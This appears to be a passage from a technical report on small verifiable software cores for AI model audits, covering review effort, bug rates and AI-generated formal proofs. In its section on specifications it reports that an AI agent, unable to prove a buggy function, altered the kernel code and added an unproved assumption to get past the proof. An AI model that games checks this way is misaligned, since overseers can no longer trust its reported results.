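| Public log of software versions | Looked for cryptographic flaws in the time available | A full cryptographic review |

The consultants reported 11 findings, none more serious than medium risk. They concluded that users had strong protection against a dishonest employee, but not against Google as an organisation. That exception matters in an audit because the evaluator must consider that the developer itself may want the prompts. Checking the software also required access to Google's internal systems, so Google decided who could check it.

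This review suggests that 60 person-days would not be enough to thoroughly review an undivided harness, which includes a full operating system and a model server. The parties would review part of it and accept the rest, as AVERI did in the Gemini pilot. The division's main benefit is therefore probably better coverage for the same effort. With a few thousand lines to review, reviewers could use the 60 person-days to read every line, test the code and try to break it.

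### Line count as a measure of risk

Supporters of small cores often use line count as a stand-in for risk, and it is a fair guide to the number of bugs. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, and found ten bugs in its 6,657 lines. That is 1.5 bugs per 1,000 lines, within Heiser's rule of thumb of one to three.

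But some lines of code are much more dangerous than others. Ebner cites figures showing that 60% of the Chrome exploits caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 used bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Historically, about half of the exploited V8 bugs were in its compilers. These compilers are only a small part of a browser, but they turn an attacker's program into machine code. A WebAssembly compiler in an audit core would do the same.

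Short functions that check attestations also deserve close attention. Anderson and colleagues describe one in Google's open-source Oak Session library, which sets up encrypted connections. The function takes a list of attestation results and checks that each successful one belongs to the current connection. If none succeeded, it has nothing to check and reports success. The consultants thought this should not happen in normal use, but recommended that the function report a failure instead.

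Line counts also leave out settings. A configuration file may turn off a protection without containing any code, and the consultants could not tell whether some of Google's programs depended on configuration files that the public log did not cover.

Line count is most useful for estimating reading time. To estimate risk, reviewers should look separately at the code that handles hostile input, the code that handles keys, and every setting the operator can change.

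### Machine-written proofs of systems software

AI agents could change these costs by proving the core correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich of MIT used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write the xv6 proof. This took 102 days, including building the verification framework, and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the rental of several cloud machines. The agents ran for 2,153 hours in total, and the researchers typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words. By comparison, seL4's first correctness proof took 11 person-years.

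The main theorem describes what may appear on the system's console. For example, if someone types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem also covers several other commands and the programs that carry them out. It holds with eight processor cores running at once and after power failures at any moment. As with SafeJIT, nobody has to trust the C compiler.

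This theorem is not enough for an audit core. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove non-interference, which an audit needs to keep the weights away from the test code. They also did not prove that the system ever produces output, but that matters little for secrecy.

The proof also rests on several trusted components:

- a public model of RISC-V processors and the tool that translates it for the proof assistant
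- the researchers' own model of memory, devices and power failures
- the proof assistant, Rocq, and its command for listing unproved assumptions
- a Python script that copies the kernel's binary into the proof

Proofs have traditionally made software harder to change. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, describes maintenance as one of the biggest burdens of formal proofs. The xv6 project updated its proof 26 times for new versions of the source code. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the slowest took 12.2 hours. Checking the whole development takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, so each party to an audit could repeat the check itself. If a core's proof took similar effort to update and check, developers could patch the core frequently and still keep its proof up to date.

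Other projects suggest that xv6 is not an exception. In a 2025 study, a language model proved 38% of a sample of theorems from FSCQ, a verified file system, according to *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026). *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports a system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent proved all 217 lemmas in a set of safety proofs for Rust's standard libraries, including the tools for sharing data between threads. These benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the percentages do not form a single trend. For SafeJIT, the verified JavaScript engine, Ebner wrote about 180 prompts, 68 of which only told the agent to continue.

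### Whether cheap proofs let the core grow

If a proof costs a few thousand dollars, the parties may not need to keep the core so small. They could add a faster compiler or support for agent tests and ask an agent to extend the proof. This works best for code whose specification stays short however long the code becomes. For example, the rule that test code must stay in its own memory is the same for a simple interpreter and a sophisticated compiler. SafeJIT contains an unverified analysis that predicts the types of variables in loops. The compiled code checks each prediction as it runs, so a wrong one can make a program slower but not unsafe.

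A graphics driver is a much worse candidate for verification. To prove anything about it, someone would first have to write a model of the GPU, and reviewers would have to trust that model. The xv6 project's models of a serial port, an interrupt controller and a disk take up 1,797 lines, and a modern GPU is much more complicated. For now, confining the driver makes more sense than verifying it.

If proofs became easy to produce, the case for dividing the harness could weaken, since an agent could prove each new release of an undivided harness safe. But the parties would still need a fixed checker and a fixed statement of what "safe" means, and these would act as a core, much as in the Dafny-based system that accepts any program that meets its specification.

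### Why people still have to read the specification

With a proof, reviewers read the theorem instead of the code. The main xv6 theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus 21,212 lines for the processor model. To understand every part of the claim, a reviewer would have to read almost four times as many lines as the kernel contains. Much of that work is reusable, because RISC-V International maintains the processor model for everyone. Only 1,591 lines describe what the system should do.

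Mistakes in this material can make a valid proof worthless. Late in the xv6 project, the researchers learned that their theorem about crashes guaranteed almost nothing, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents after every restart. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. Another agent could not prove a function that contained a bug, so it changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get around the problem.

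The trusted models can be wrong too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared theirs with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. Their 77 tests revealed 35 differences. Many were harmless, but the model's disk always handled requests in order, while the emulator's disk could reorder them. The researchers corrected the model and then had to revise the proof of the disk driver.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar problem in a project by Tobias Philipp. An agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including an implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic. A proof tool confirmed 49,280 conditions, and supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand. The software still had several critical defects that the proofs did not catch.

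*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as agents improve at writing code and proofs, the bottleneck shifts to turning people's intentions into the right formal specification. This is harder in an audit because the developer and the evaluator have different intentions. An agent can help each side look for gaps, but it cannot decide for them how much a result may reveal. Both sides therefore must read the theorem, the list of assumptions and the release policy, and check at each new version of the core that none of these has changed.

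### One core for every audit

Sharing a core saves far more review work than dividing a single harness. Suppose ten pairs of developers and evaluators each spend 70 person-days in the first year reviewing their own core, for a total of 700. If they shared one core, they could commission three independent reviews of it for a total of 210 person-days.

One objection to a shared core is that it is a single point of failure. One flaw could expose every developer's weights and every evaluator's prompts, so attackers would have good reason to focus on the core. A flaw that affected results would also cast doubt on every score the core had signed.

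Each audit runs its own copy of the core with its own keys, so breaking into one copy does not give an attacker access to the others. Private AI Compute, by contrast, depends on a central service, Borg Prime, which checks each server's attestation and issues the tokens that servers use to recognise one another. Anyone who controlled Borg Prime could admit a modified server that copied users' data. If an audit's enclave shuts down when the audit ends, an attacker who discovers a flaw in October cannot use it to recover weights from an audit in June, although an attacker who already knew about the flaw in June could have taken them then.

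Separate harnesses would also have common points of failure, because most of them would share Linux, the same few processors and the same model servers. These shared components are larger and harder to review than a small core would be.

A shared core should also attract more scrutiny. Gloria Z observes that security components shared by parties who distrust each other tend to become public goods, as encryption software and operating-system kernels have. For example, Mozilla, the University of California San Diego, Akamai and F5 all took part in the search for flaws in Wasmtime, and everyone who uses the runtime benefited. But someone has to pay for this work, and a core used only for AI audits would have far fewer users than Wasmtime.

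Trask and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot use identical chip firmware to single out a victim. The same is true of a core whose measurement is public, but identical software does not protect against an attacker who wants everyone's secrets.

The parties could reduce the remaining risk by using two cores from independent teams. Like repeating an audit on different makers' chips, this would help to check the score but not to protect the secrets. Secrecy improves only if one barrier sits inside the other, so that an attacker has to break both. The core could, for example, run test code in WebAssembly inside a separate virtual machine. Even if this doubled the work of reviewing the core, review in the first example would take 384 person-days a year, still about a quarter of the undivided total.
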